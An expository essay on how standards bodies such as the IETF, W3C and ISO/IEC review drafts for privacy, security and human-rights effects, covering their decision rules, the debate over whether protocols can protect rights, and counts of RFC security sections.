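# Human rights, privacy and safety review in technical standards bodies: the internet record and the prospects for AI

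## How standards are made and where a value commitment can be lost

A technical standard is a specification that separate makers can follow so that their products work together. Standards fix the shape of a plug, the format of a web page and the order in which two computers exchange messages when they open a connection. Standards bodies write them, and in these bodies companies, states or individual engineers agree on a text that others may then adopt. Since the 1990s some engineers and advocates have pressed these bodies to ask whether a draft exposes people to surveillance or censorship, as well as whether it works. A value commitment is a stated aim such as privacy, human rights or safety, and a values review checks a draft against that aim before approval. Committees that write standards for artificial intelligence now face the same demand.

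Most standards bind nobody by themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open body that writes most of the internet's core protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. The IETF's definition, given in *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004), is that a standard describes how to do something, and anyone who claims to follow the standard should do it that way. The IETF does not require anyone to use its standards or check whether they do. In an introduction to its own work, it denies that it can "control, or even patrol" the internet.

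Companies follow voluntary standards mainly because their products have to connect to everyone else's. If a phone maker invented its own way of joining a wireless network, its phones would not work on any existing network. Knodel, Salazar and Ansari (2023), in *A Guide to the Internet Engineering Task Force for Public Interest Advocates*, point to two further motives: governments use IETF standards as benchmarks when they buy technology, and a company that helps write a standard can steer it towards its own patents and existing products.

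This dependence also makes a choice hard to reverse. Once millions of devices send messages in one format, a manufacturer that changes the format alone cuts its devices off from the rest, and old equipment stays in service for years. A design can become this hard to change before any standards body has looked at it. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* (Shah and Kesan, 2001) describes how the IETF set out to standardise a way for websites to remember their visitors. The IETF started from a proposal that gave more weight to privacy than the cookies the browser company Netscape had already shipped, but it then switched to Netscape's design, largely because that design worked and was already in wide use.

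European law gives organisations a stronger reason to follow some voluntary standards, known as harmonised standards. One of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes each harmonised standard at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The law states general requirements, and the standard supplies the technical detail.

Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, products that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities then treat them as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. A maker may choose another route, but must then show by other means that the product complies. Without the citation there is no presumption, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report led by ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups that works on standards.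 JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing such standards for the EU's AI Act.

### Three kinds of standards body

The rules an outsider must follow to raise an objection differ between standards bodies. The IETF is open to individuals. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, is a consortium of organisations, most visibly companies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national delegations, as do CEN and CENELEC in Europe.

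| | Who may take part | Who decides | Who can read drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | A chair judges consensus, then a steering group approves | Anyone |
| W3C | Staff of member organisations, W3C staff, invited experts | The working group, then W3C staff and the members | Anyone, for published drafts |
| ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC | Experts whom national bodies nominate, and liaison organisations | National bodies, by vote | National bodies, their committees and liaison organisations |

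The IETF has participants but no members, so there is no clear way to say who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives this as one reason why the IETF decides by rough consensus instead of voting. A chair asks for objections and the reasons behind them, then judges whether the group has dealt with each one. The group can deal with an objection by rejecting it. If a participant points out a real shortcoming, and the group understands it but decides that fixing it is not worth the drawbacks, the chair may declare rough consensus even though the participant still objects. Because headcounts do not decide the outcome, Resnick argues that even five supporters against a hundred opponents might amount to rough consensus, provided the group has already answered the hundred's objections.

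A lone privacy advocate does better under this rule than under a vote, since one good unanswered argument can hold up a draft. But the outcome depends heavily on what the chair counts as a technical problem. The advocate can appeal, first to the area director who supervises the working group, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a senior oversight committee. The IETF's June 2026 draft of its process rules also lets people outside the working group appeal this way, if they start within two months of the decision becoming public.

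W3C's members are organisations, and it has no membership class for individuals, although a group's chair and staff contact can admit a non-member as an "invited expert". Under W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), each member organisation has one seat on an Advisory Committee, which reviews formal proposals. Most working groups hold their technical discussions on public mailing lists or on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Mozilla's *Standards/Participating in a W3C Group*. A non-member can therefore read and join the discussions, but has no seat on the Advisory Committee. If nobody can find a solution that satisfies a Formal Objection, a W3C council upholds or overrules it. Industry foundations, which companies fund to maintain shared software and specifications, are also organised around member organisations, though each writes its own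 charter and their openness varies.

In standards bodies made up of national delegations, each country's standards organisation holds the vote. It gathers companies, officials and other interested parties in a "mirror committee", which agrees a national position and supplies experts. An advocacy group normally has to work through such a committee. International and regional organisations can instead apply for liaison status, one technical committee at a time, but ECOS notes that liaisons may only comment on drafts, not vote. In June 2023, about 34% of CEN's standards came from ISO and about 74% of CENELEC's came from IEC, so participants in a European committee may also find that the main choices have already been made elsewhere.

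The voting rule at ISO and IEC leaves some objections out of the count. The rule is set out in their first fully common rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026, according to the timetable in a notice from ISO (2026). For a draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members, the countries that have undertaken to work actively in the committee, must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without a technical comment are not counted.

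Suppose 30 countries vote, 24 of them P-members, and six P-members and two non-P-members vote no. Three-quarters of the P-members are in favour, which is enough, but eight of the 30 votes, about 27%, are against, so the draft fails. Now suppose one of the two non-P-members sent only a sentence about human rights, and the committee's leadership and then the management board above it declined to treat this as a technical comment. That country's vote is not counted. Seven of the remaining 29 votes, about 24%, are against, and the draft passes.

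### From first draft to product

In a hypothetical specification for wireless networks in hotels and trains, an engineer at a router company wants to spare guests from logging in every time they return. In the engineer's design, a phone sends its factory-assigned serial number when it connects, so the network can recognise a returning guest. Because the number never changes, anyone who runs several of these networks, or can watch their traffic, can follow a phone and its owner from city to city. A privacy researcher later suggests that the phone generate a different random number for each network. A hotel could then still recognise its guest, but two hotels could no longer match their records.

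The researcher has no say at the start. Knodel and colleagues observe that companies commonly develop a technology for a long time before bringing it to the IETF. By then, the router company may have working code built around the serial number.

Outsiders can comment once the engineer posts the text as an Internet-Draft, a public working document with no official standing. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the steps that follow. A draft replacement with the same title (Salz and Bradner, 2026) incorporates the later amendments. *2026bis update* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a progress report to the IETF, shows that a working group was still revising the replacement in summer 2026. If a working group adopts the hotel draft, its participants argue over it and rewrite it on a public mailing list for six months to two years or more. The researcher can send comments and propose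 replacement wording throughout.

When the working group considers the text finished, the steering group announces a last call of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment. The steering group then approves the document or sends it back. An approved text becomes an RFC, a numbered document in a series that holds internet standards as well as research notes and other papers that are not standards. A new standard normally enters as a Proposed Standard, which does not usually require anyone to have implemented it. The higher level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use.

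At W3C, a text goes from Working Draft to Candidate Recommendation to Recommendation, and the members review it before it becomes a Recommendation (Daoust, *Process 2025*, 2025). W3C removed the separate stage for that review in August 2025 (W3C, 2025).

At ISO and IEC the researcher would wait much longer to see a draft. Experts nominated by the national bodies prepare the working draft among themselves. The committee draft then goes to the participating and observing countries for eight to sixteen weeks of comment, and the enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote. Someone without a place on a mirror committee or the backing of a liaison organisation has no formal way to comment while the experts decide what the phone sends.

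After a standard is published, the router company alone decides whether to build the feature, which options to include and which settings are the default. The standard limits these choices only if the company wants to claim conformity. Specifications distinguish what an implementation "must" do from what it "should" do and what it "may" do, and a product can conform while leaving out everything under "may". The IETF does not inspect products. A regulator or a large customer might object, but the researcher who followed the mailing list for two years has no further formal way to intervene until somebody proposes a revision.

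### Five steps

A value commitment lasts only if it gets through five steps: someone states it, someone applies it to the draft, the group writes the result into the text, manufacturers deploy it in products, and later versions and products keep it. The objection to the serial number could fail at any of these steps. Evidence that a commitment passed one step is poor evidence that it passed the next. For example, reading a published RFC is enough to learn what was written about tracking, but learning what phones transmit requires measuring them.

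A value commitment fails at the outset if the standards body has never stated an aim that covers it. The IETF is fairly well placed in this respect, since Alvestrand wrote that "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF" and named openness and fairness among its commitments. But he also confined the IETF to matters on which it has technical competence, so a chair might accept that messages need encryption and still rule that tracking hotel guests is a question for legislators.

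Even if the aim is on record and covers tracking, somebody must still check the draft against it. W3C does this routinely through horizontal review, in which specialist groups check every specification for one concern, such as privacy or accessibility. Elsewhere, the check may depend on a volunteer who happens to notice a problem. If the researcher first reads the hotel draft during last call, the comment is valid, but acting on it would mean reopening a message format that the group settled a year earlier and that two companies have already implemented.

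A timely and well-argued objection can still fail to change what the phone sends. The group may agree that the serial number permits tracking but decide that a change would break existing routers, and under rough consensus the chair could properly accept that decision. Or the authors may warn about tracking in the considerations section but leave the serial number in place. That section is the part of a specification that discusses its effects on security, privacy or human rights. A third possibility is that the specification says a phone "may" use the random number. The researcher could report that as a win, although nobody would be required to use the random number.

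Even if the text of a standard is good, its value commitment can be lost in deployment. Suppose that, under the final version, phones "should" use the random number. A hotel chain that wants to link guests' stays across its properties could still ask the router company for equipment that gives returning guests the quick login only if their phones send the serial number. Phone makers might then comply to avoid complaints about slow logins. It is also possible that nobody implements the specification and hotels keep using whatever they used before.

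The last step has no end date. Three years later, someone proposes a stable number again, this time to detect fraud, and the researcher has changed jobs. Under the IETF's draft rules, a new version of an Internet Standard must go through the whole process as if it were a new specification, so both critics and supporters of the serial number get another hearing. The old version may also stay valid to support equipment already in use, so routers that follow it may not get the improvements in the new one. A company that loses the argument at the IETF can take its proposal to a different standards body, a move known as forum shifting. If a consortium then publishes the serial number as an extension and the large hotel chains ask for it, phones will follow the consortium's version even though the IETF's text remains as the researcher wanted it.

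## The argument over whether a protocol can protect a right

In the hotel example, changing one number in a message format stops two hotels from matching their records. Scholars and engineers disagree about how often a standard affects people that much. The argument took its present form in late 2014, when two advocates asked the IETF's research counterpart, the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), to study how protocols affect freedom of expression and association. *Human Rights at the IETF* (Varon and ten Oever, 2015) describes the mixed reception the request got. The IRTF set up a research group on Human Rights Protocol Considerations (HRPC) in 2015.

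### The case for review

Supporters of review reason roughly like this:

1. A protocol makes some conduct easy and other conduct difficult or impossible.
2. Some of that conduct exercises a right, as a private conversation does, or interferes with one, as eavesdropping does.
3. People who write protocols therefore already make choices that affect rights.
4. People who make such choices should know what they are choosing, if they can find out at a tolerable cost.
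5. So a standards body should check its drafts for effects on rights.

Cath and Floridi (2016), in *The Design of the Internet's Architecture by the Internet Engineering Task Force*, argue that the internet's design reflects choices, since engineers could have built it with proprietary protocols, payment for each connection or central control. They quote the internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis, who holds that decisions in protocols "embed values" and reflect the interests of the people who develop them.

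Cath and Floridi give four reasons why the IETF's influence gives it a duty to protect human rights. People increasingly need the internet to exercise their rights. IETF standards do much to determine what people can connect to, and how. The IETF has protected some rights in the past, and because its work is global, it can no longer choose which rights to protect. Cath and Floridi conclude that the IETF has a moral responsibility to uphold the whole Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

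The grounds given do not support such a broad conclusion. The Declaration also covers paid holidays, and an organisation that once acted on privacy, where it had expertise, has not committed itself to every other right. Cath and Floridi's practical proposal is much more modest. They want protocol authors to document possible harms, as those authors already do for security and privacy. They advise against building rights directly into protocols for now, partly because powerful companies and governments might leave the IETF. The HRPC group took the same approach with the guidelines that ten Oever and Cath (2017) published in *RFC 8280*.

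### Can engineers stay neutral?

One engineer joked to Cath that a conscientious colleague would never write a procedure to destroy Baghdad, only one to destroy a city whose name the user fills in. The serious point was that a general-purpose tool is neutral, so whoever uses it is responsible.

But Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues wrote in *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002) that "there is no such thing as value-neutral design." A tool can treat all its users alike and still give each of them a dangerous ability. In the hotel example, the serial number helps the chain, the police and a stalker alike, and the random number stops all three. Neither format favours a particular user, yet the choice matters a great deal to the phone's owner.

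Some engineers accept this and still want rights kept out of the discussion. At the 2014 meeting, Dan Harkins feared that the proposed research would politicise protocols. Rival companies and hostile states can share one network partly because they argue about engineering, and these engineers worry that cooperation will end if the participants have to argue about politics. Northeastern University's *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force*, a study of the IETF's mailing lists, likewise traces resistance to fears for neutrality and interoperability more than to doubts about human rights.

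Pointing out that technology has political effects does not answer this worry, because someone can agree and still think the discussion does more harm than good. Varon and ten Oever replied that orderly study would spare the IETF from making hurried decisions after each scandal. They could point to the recent scandal of 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and the IETF responded with a short document declaring pervasive monitoring an attack. In *RFC 9446* (2023), a collection of essays by Farrell, Badii and colleagues, Stephen Farrell recalls that the document's last call drew more than 1,000 emails.

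### The case against

The best-known critique comes from Mueller and Badiei (2019), in *Requiem for a Dream*, who call human rights "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment". The sceptics' reasoning is:

1. Whether people enjoy a right depends mainly on laws, markets and the decisions of those who deploy technology.
2. A standards body controls only the text of the standard.
3. A better text will therefore usually make little difference by itself.
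4. So a review that is meant to protect rights through the text promises something it cannot deliver.

Mueller and a graduate student, Colin Kiernan, tested this on TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. They compared three explanations of a standard's political effects: the interest groups that shaped it, the accumulated decisions of its adopters, and politics built into the protocol itself. Built-in politics explained the least, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New research paper on the politics of protocols* (2020). TLS 1.3 strengthens confidentiality if companies adopt it as intended. But corporate network operators wanted to keep seeing their own traffic, the European standards body ETSI produced an alternative, and authoritarian governments began to block the new protocol.

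This evidence concerns one protocol, and some of it supports both sides. A government has little reason to block a protocol that makes no difference to its surveillance, so the blocking suggests that this one did. The blocking also supports the narrower claim that a good specification cannot guarantee that a right is protected.

Mueller's own earlier work also offers some evidence for the supporters. Whois let anyone look up the name and contact details of a domain name's owner, and it survived for a decade despite conflicting with European data protection law. In *Disrupting Global Governance*, Mueller and Chango attribute its survival partly to the power of a default, because once the system published everyone's details, people who wanted privacy had to claim it against an established practice. The way the practice ended better supports the sceptics. Engineers tried more than once to design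 a replacement that could restrict access. According to Farzaneh Badii (the Badiei of *Requiem for a Dream*), the organisation that oversees domain names did not have to consider requiring the eventual replacement until the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into being.

Sceptics argue that outcomes depend mainly on law and markets, which still leaves room for protocols to have some effect. A check that takes little effort could therefore be worth making if it occasionally prevents a bad default. The sceptics have a better point about how advocates spend their time, since someone who believes that a protocol can guarantee a right may spend years on a mailing list when a regulator or a browser company would have been the better target.

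Badii wants to keep review. In the 2023 essay she gives four possible reasons why internet communities have failed to put rights first: rights conflict with each other, no protocol can prevent some violations, engineers cannot easily tell in advance what they should do, and law or markets can keep a good protocol from being used. She proposes a fuller impact assessment that continues after a protocol is deployed. Badiei and Fidler, in *The Would-Be Technocracy*, likewise want researchers to analyse protocols in context.

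Her example of what engineers can miss is a possible legal difference between older (IPv4) and newer (IPv6) internet addresses that can't be learned from the two specifications. IPv4 addresses have a resale market, so sanctions law may treat them as valuable property and keep sanctioned countries from acquiring them. IPv6 addresses may not be restricted in this way.

### Law, foresight and mandate

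Human rights treaties put duties on governments, so an engineer who publishes a careless draft doesn't violate them. Cath and Floridi concede that the obligations of non-state actors are much less clear, and rest their case mostly on a moral duty. That is a fair reply, because a designer can make it easier for a government to violate rights without violating them directly. But there is still a practical difficulty, because courts interpret rights broadly and locally, while a protocol needs one narrow definition that works everywhere. A commentator in CircleID's *Human Rights and Regular Internet Users* (2017) complained that there was no consensus on what human rights are and that advocates at the IETF obsessed over "a very narrow set of issues". The HRPC founders had started with only two rights to keep the research manageable.

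One objection is that nobody can review uses that nobody has thought of yet. Designers already have trouble describing their own work. According to a book review by the Internet Governance Project, engineers sometimes wrote down the internet's architectural principles ten or fifteen years after they had built the protocols.

Reviewers can often identify a danger by noticing what a design would allow, without predicting how it will be used. Badii writes that before 2013 the IETF knew of the technical weaknesses that the National Security Agency exploited, but many engineers wrongly thought that mass surveillance would cost too much to be practical. Nottingham, in *RFC 8890* (2020), recommends designing for the worst environment because "if a user can be harmed, they probably will be, somewhere". This approach works well for a permanent serial number, whose dangers follow from what the message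 contains, but it would not have helped anyone foresee the effect of sanctions on IPv4 addresses.

The legitimacy objection, which Cath and Floridi take from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is harder to answer. The objection is that people constrained by a technical design ought to have some say in the process that produced it. The IETF is unelected, and its participants are mostly engineers from large companies. Even Nottingham, who wants them to favour users, writes that they have no "unique insight" into what is good for users. Critics can therefore ask why these engineers should decide how much privacy to trade for security.

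Supporters answer that refusing to decide also has consequences. In 2000 the IETF declined to write standards for wiretapping. David Clark, who co-wrote *Tussle in Cyberspace*, told an IETF meeting in 2017 that other organisations then wrote them (Marsan 2017). This shows that abstaining does not keep wiretapping off the network, but it does not give engineers a mandate to decide such questions. One could reasonably conclude that the IETF was right to leave the matter to others.

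A better answer is to ask authors only to disclose the effects of a design, and to leave the balancing to legislators, courts and the companies that deploy it. Ten Oever said at the same meeting that engineers would not replace judges or lawmakers. The drawback is that companies can ignore what they read, and Cath and Floridi admit that security and privacy considerations have historically been weak for this reason. A review with the power to stop a draft would give more protection, but it would again raise the question of who authorised the reviewers.

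### Leaving room for conflict, or favouring users

Clark and colleagues use the word "tussle" for the struggle between people on the internet who want incompatible things. For example, music fans share recordings and rights holders try to stop them, or governments put users behind firewalls and users tunnel out. They advise designers to let the outcome differ from place to place, separate the contested part of a system from the rest, and let each party express its preferences. The domain name system lacks this separation because its names both identify machines and express trademarks, so trademark disputes interfere with the running of the network.

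Cath and Floridi contrast this with a 2010 paper by Ian Brown and others, who want universal values "baked into the architecture". Clark also co-wrote the 2010 paper, which makes the contrast less sharp. By 2017 he was telling engineers that they design the playing field, not the result of the game, but that clever engineers can tilt the field. A designer who follows this advice still has to decide which choices to offer and to whom.

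Nottingham proposes that the IETF favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, such as network operators or equipment vendors. "End users" here means human beings, including some who never use the system, such as a person in a photograph that software processes. A working group can apply this rule without interpreting human rights treaties. Engineers would also have a duty to seek out and consult the communities they affect, rather than wait for them to join a mailing list.

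RFC 8890 has limited authority. The Internet Architecture Board published it, and it did not go through the IETF's consensus process, as RIPE Labs' *The Internet is for Empowerment of End Users* points out. The RFC also does not define "negative impact", so each working group must agree on what counts as harm. Its rule of putting users ahead of companies gives little guidance when two users want opposite things.

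### A dissident and a parent

Before a browser can open a website, it must look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. These lookups were traditionally unencrypted, so an internet provider could read the name of each site and refuse to answer. A newer protocol, DNS over HTTPS, encrypts the lookup on its way to the server that answers it. Mozilla began to secure lookups in its Firefox browser in 2018, which ARTICLE 19 counted as a step forward for human rights in *Privacy and internet infrastructure*. Badii reports that opponents of the protocol cite child protection and police access to data.

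Suppose a government orders an internet provider to block an opposition news site, and a parent in another country pays a provider to block pornography. Both providers read the domain name in each lookup and withhold the site's address. If the browser encrypts its lookups and sends them to another operator's server, both blocks fail. The protocol cannot preserve the parent's filter while defeating the government's block, because it cannot distinguish between them.

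Engineers take a side even if they leave DNS lookups unencrypted, because that keeps child-protection filters working but exposes dissidents to surveillance. Encrypting lookups hides the names of the sites people visit, which protects dissidents but blocks filters that need to read those names. Both effects follow directly from hiding the name, so engineers can't claim they were unforeseeable. The objection that engineers lack the legitimacy to make this choice applies with full force, because privacy and the protection of children both have a claim to be rights and nobody asked engineers to rank them.

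Clark and colleagues would let people choose who answers their DNS lookups. In 2002 they mentioned parents choosing a news server to keep their children away from certain newsgroups. Similarly, a parent could choose a DNS server that filters, and a dissident could choose one abroad. This approach is attractive, but whoever sets the browser's default makes the choice for most people. A teenager may also change the setting back, and a government can block the foreign server.

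Nottingham's rule puts both the dissident and the parent ahead of the providers, since he says the interests of a browsing child's parents may be relevant. When users' interests conflict, he advises engineers to minimise harm and to avoid trade-offs if they can reach the goal another way. That advice probably favours encryption, because the parent can install a filter on the child's device that reads the domain name before the browser encrypts it. The dissident may have no equally simple alternative to encryption.

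A sceptic would be right to reply that the result now depends on whether device filters work, what the browser company chooses and how hard the government tries. But a browser company can only turn on encrypted lookups if somebody has designed them.

### What each side should expect to find

The two sides have not set out forecasts in this form, but their arguments commit them to different expectations.

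| Where to look | If supporters of review are right | If sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts before and after a review | Reviewers find problems the authors had missed, and the protocol's behaviour changes | Authors add warnings, or make changes they already wanted |
| Networks after publication | Tracking or blocking becomes measurably harder where companies use the protective design | Operators leave it off or work around it, and people's exposure barely changes |
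| One protocol under different laws | Users gain some protection in most countries | Protection varies widely with law and market |
| Drafts that powerful companies oppose | Some protections survive in the text and in products | The companies win, or take their proposal to another standards body |

If a large company deploys a privacy feature that it wanted anyway, both sides can cite the result as support. Cases where protection has drawbacks for the company are more informative, and the supporters' own research is discouraging about them. Cath and Floridi concluded from 30 interviews, IETF documents and observation of IETF meetings that values enter protocols only when there is a clear technical justification, no strong commercial or political resistance, and a fit with the IETF's idea of an open, connected internet.

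Clark and colleagues also predict that people will break protocols that force a single outcome, while protocols that allow several will survive. If strict protections last as well as flexible ones, the case for designing flexible protocols is much weaker.

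## What the review guidelines ask, and how often specifications comply

In the mildest form of values review, protocol authors simply write down what a design could do to people. The IETF has required them to do this for security since 1993. It and its sister organisations later published guidance of varying force on privacy, mass surveillance and human rights. Researchers have counted how often authors address some of these subjects, and the counts give some idea of how much difference it makes to require this rather than advise it.

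### Security: a one-sentence rule

In October 1993 Jon Postel, editor of the RFC series, published a style guide, RFC 1543. A single sentence told authors to include a section near the end of every RFC on the security considerations of its main topic, but Postel did not explain what the section should contain. Some authors had been writing such sections since 1990. The first, in a document Postel co-wrote, read "Security issues are not discussed in this memo", as *Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) points out. Kristol (2001), in *HTTP Cookies*, recalls that even after the new rule, many authors simply wrote that there were no security issues.

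Ten years later, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gave RFC authors detailed instructions. It is a Best Current Practice, the IETF's label for agreed rules and recommendations. Authors must discuss eavesdropping, replay (resending a recorded message), message insertion, deletion and modification, denial of service, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly sits between two parties and can alter what they send. Authors may declare one of these attacks out of scope but must explain why.

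*Reviewing for Privacy in Internet and Web Standard-Setting* (Doty, 2015) describes three points at which the IETF enforces the rule. Software first checks that a submitted draft contains the section. Volunteers in a Security Directorate then read the drafts assigned to them. Finally, the draft goes to the steering group, which includes two area directors for security, whom one participant called "a force to be reckoned with". The group can send a document back if the section is weak.

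### Privacy: advice that authors may decline

In the 1990s the steering group treated privacy as part of security. John Morris and Alan Davidson went further in 2003 and proposed a public policy assessment for every IETF standard. According to *Facilitate, don't mandate* (Rabkin, Doty and Mulligan, 2010), nobody commented publicly on their draft, and it expired. Interest had grown by the end of 2010, when the Internet Architecture Board, W3C and others held a workshop on privacy. But *Report from the Internet Privacy Workshop* (Cooper, 2012) acknowledges that the participants were still far from knowing how to deal with privacy systematically.

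The Internet Architecture Board published its guidance, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), in July 2013 as RFC 6973. It lists nine threats to privacy. Four overlap with security: surveillance, compromise of stored data, intrusion, and misattribution (blaming one person's conduct on another). The other five are correlation, identification, secondary use, disclosure, and exclusion, which means keeping people unaware of the data others hold about them.

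The main threat in the hotel example is correlation, because the chain can combine records of separate stays. A security reviewer might well miss this, because nobody has broken into a system or read a message meant for someone else.

RFC 6973 groups its questions under data minimisation, user participation, security and general matters. For instance, authors should consider which identifiers they could omit or make less identifying without defeating the protocol's purpose. An engineer who took that seriously would probably think of the random number without a privacy researcher's help. Cooper and colleagues do not expect designers to imagine every use. HTTP, the web's main protocol, can carry a personal home page or a patient's health records, but someone who writes an extension to it need only describe the risks of the extension and its foreseeable uses.

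Specification authors also decide whether to include a privacy section. In RFC 6973, Cooper and colleagues say that a specification for compressing audio, for example, does not need to discuss privacy, and that other specifications can cover it in the security section. Tschofenig (2014), a co-author, described the RFC as "guidance – not a mandate". By contrast, he thought that nobody could realistically standardise a new protocol without security protections or a strong reason for omitting them.

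Three years after publication, protocol designers had become more aware of privacy but used the checklist only occasionally, according to slides from the IETF's July 2016 meeting. How much attention a draft received still depended heavily on which authors, reviewers and area directors were involved. The IETF had earlier tried to set up a Privacy Directorate like the one for security, but Doty reports that it dropped the effort for lack of activity.

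### Mass surveillance: an attack by definition

After the Snowden disclosures, several hundred people at the IETF's November 2013 meeting considered whether standards should treat pervasive surveillance as an attack. IETF participants answer such questions by humming, and Doty records a strong hum in favour and silence against. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote up this position as RFC 7258, which the IETF published in 2014 as a Best Current Practice. It therefore has IETF consensus, unlike RFC 6973.

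RFC 7258 tells designers to mitigate mass surveillance where possible, in existing protocols as well as new ones. It does not require a separate section on surveillance, because it classifies mass surveillance as an attack and specification authors already had to discuss attacks in their security sections. "Attack" is a technical term here and applies regardless of motive, so working groups do not have to judge why data is being collected. An agency that collects phones' serial numbers from every hotel in a city is an attacker in this sense, even if a court has approved the collection.

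### From a right to a question

The HRPC group wanted to know how protocols can enable or restrict human rights, and whether guidelines could help engineers make informed decisions about this. Because it belongs to the IRTF, it can publish research but cannot set rules for IETF authors. Ten Oever and Cath describe how the group got from rights to technical properties in RFC 8280:

1. Researchers listed protocols that might affect freedom of expression and association, using the text of RFCs and suggestions from engineers.
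2. They extracted the technical concepts that came up often in those RFCs, such as reliability and interoperability.
3. They agreed on a definition of each concept, from IETF documents where possible.
4. They split each right into components and matched these to the concepts.

For freedom of assembly and association, this produced six concepts: connectivity, decentralisation, censorship resistance, anonymity, pseudonymity and security. Pseudonymity means that a person can use a lasting identifier that others cannot immediately link to the person's offline identity. Suppose employees meet in a hotel to organise a union. If their employer can use their phones' serial numbers to learn who attended, some will stay away next time.

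To answer the pseudonymity questions, the engineer must say whether the protocol uses data derived from a person's device, and whether it generates anything that someone could tie closely to an identifiable person. The protocol in the hotel draft does both. These answers give the working group something specific to discuss, though RFC 8280 does not specify what the engineer should do next.

Grover and ten Oever (2024), in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, revised the questions in RFC 9620. Their questions about identifiers are more precise, and they separate the two hotel designs well:

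| Question about the identifier | Factory serial number | Random number for each network |
|---|---|---|
| Is it persistent? | Yes, for the life of the phone | Yes, but only on one network |
| Does it appear in several contexts? | Yes, in every hotel | No |
| Can the user reset it without disrupting the protocol? | No | Yes, at the price of one more login |
| Can anyone besides the phone and the network see it? | Yes, anyone who watches the traffic | Yes, but it links visits to one network only |
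| Does it lead to a real identity? | Yes, once one hotel has matched it to a guest | Only at a hotel that has matched it |

Because the researchers derived the questions from concepts that engineers already wrote about, the questions cover identifiers and encryption well but are less likely to uncover a harm that IETF documents have no word for. The only one that might have led an engineer to Badii's example of sanctions law and IPv4 addresses is a general request to consider negative consequences, which Grover and ten Oever added at the end.

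The list is also long. The 2016 slides advised the HRPC group to take one area at a time and concentrate on subjects that lacked guidance, since security, privacy and internationalisation were already well covered. RFC 8280 (2017) has 19 headings, including all three of those subjects, and RFC 9620 (2024) has 21. Some of the additions are useful. For example, the privacy entry in RFC 8280 named freedom of expression and non-discrimination as the rights at stake but left out the right to privacy itself, which RFC 9620 includes.

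Grover and ten Oever state that RFC 9620 "is not an IETF product and is not a standard". It has the consensus of the research group only. They also decline to recommend specific practices or to say how engineers should balance human rights against other design goals. But in their new entry on remedy, the right of a victim to obtain redress, they weigh that right against privacy. They conclude that a protocol that lets others identify individual users, even to help police trace an abuser, is most likely inconsistent with human rights because it would expose everyone in order to catch a few.

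Both human rights documents warn that nobody can judge a protocol's impact from its design alone. Grover and ten Oever therefore suggest that reviewers also interview the protocol's authors and the people it affects, and test running code.

### W3C's questionnaire and principles

W3C reviewers mostly deal with features that browsers offer to websites, such as access to a camera or the user's location. W3C's *Privacy Anti-Patterns in Standards* explains that if a standard includes a harmful feature, browser makers can protect their users only by departing from the standard.

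W3C's architecture and privacy groups now maintain the *Self-Review Questionnaire: Security and Privacy*, which began as one engineer's draft. Authors state what information a feature exposes to websites and whether that is the minimum it needs. They also explain whether the feature gives access to sensors, whether it stores anything between browsing sessions, and how it behaves in a browser's private mode. These questions are narrower than the HRPC group's and easier to answer from a draft. Authors also have a practical reason to answer them, because W3C's reviewers expect to see the answers when authors ask for a review.

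An author can answer every question truthfully without settling whether the exposure is acceptable. The *Privacy Principles*, which W3C endorsed as a formal Statement in May 2025, give reviewers criteria for judging the answers. One principle is that websites and browsers should transfer only the data that users' goals require or that fits their wishes and interests. The principles do not bind companies, but reviewers can cite them as the position of W3C as a whole.

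### What the counts show

Doty used a program to count how many RFCs, and how many W3C technical reports since 1995, mention "security" or "privacy". By his 2015 figures, almost every RFC since the early 1990s mentions security, while the share that mentions privacy levelled off at about 20%. W3C did not then formally require a security or privacy section. About 35% of its documents mentioned security and about 20% mentioned privacy, and neither share changed much over time.

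Part of the gap between nearly 100% and 20% comes from the method, so the gap overstates the effect of the rule. Once every RFC contains the heading "Security Considerations", every RFC mentions security, even if its authors wrote only that there was nothing to discuss.

Length is a somewhat better measure. Doty found very short sections in the 1990s and many longer ones in the 15 years before 2015, although minimal sections remained. He calls his figures estimates because inconsistent formatting made sections hard to detect. Reading the text gives a harsher picture of the early years. Rabkin and colleagues examined 20 RFCs from 1996, three years after the rule, and found that only three had anything substantive on security, and those three offered just a few general sentences.

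Whitaker and colleagues made a larger count, of 8,437 RFCs up to August 2018. They compared the periods before and after the 1993 rule and the 2003 guidelines:

| | Before the 1993 rule | From the rule to the 2003 guidelines | From the guidelines to August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Average length of the section | 39 words | 170 words | 324 words |
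| Average number of topics covered, out of ten | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

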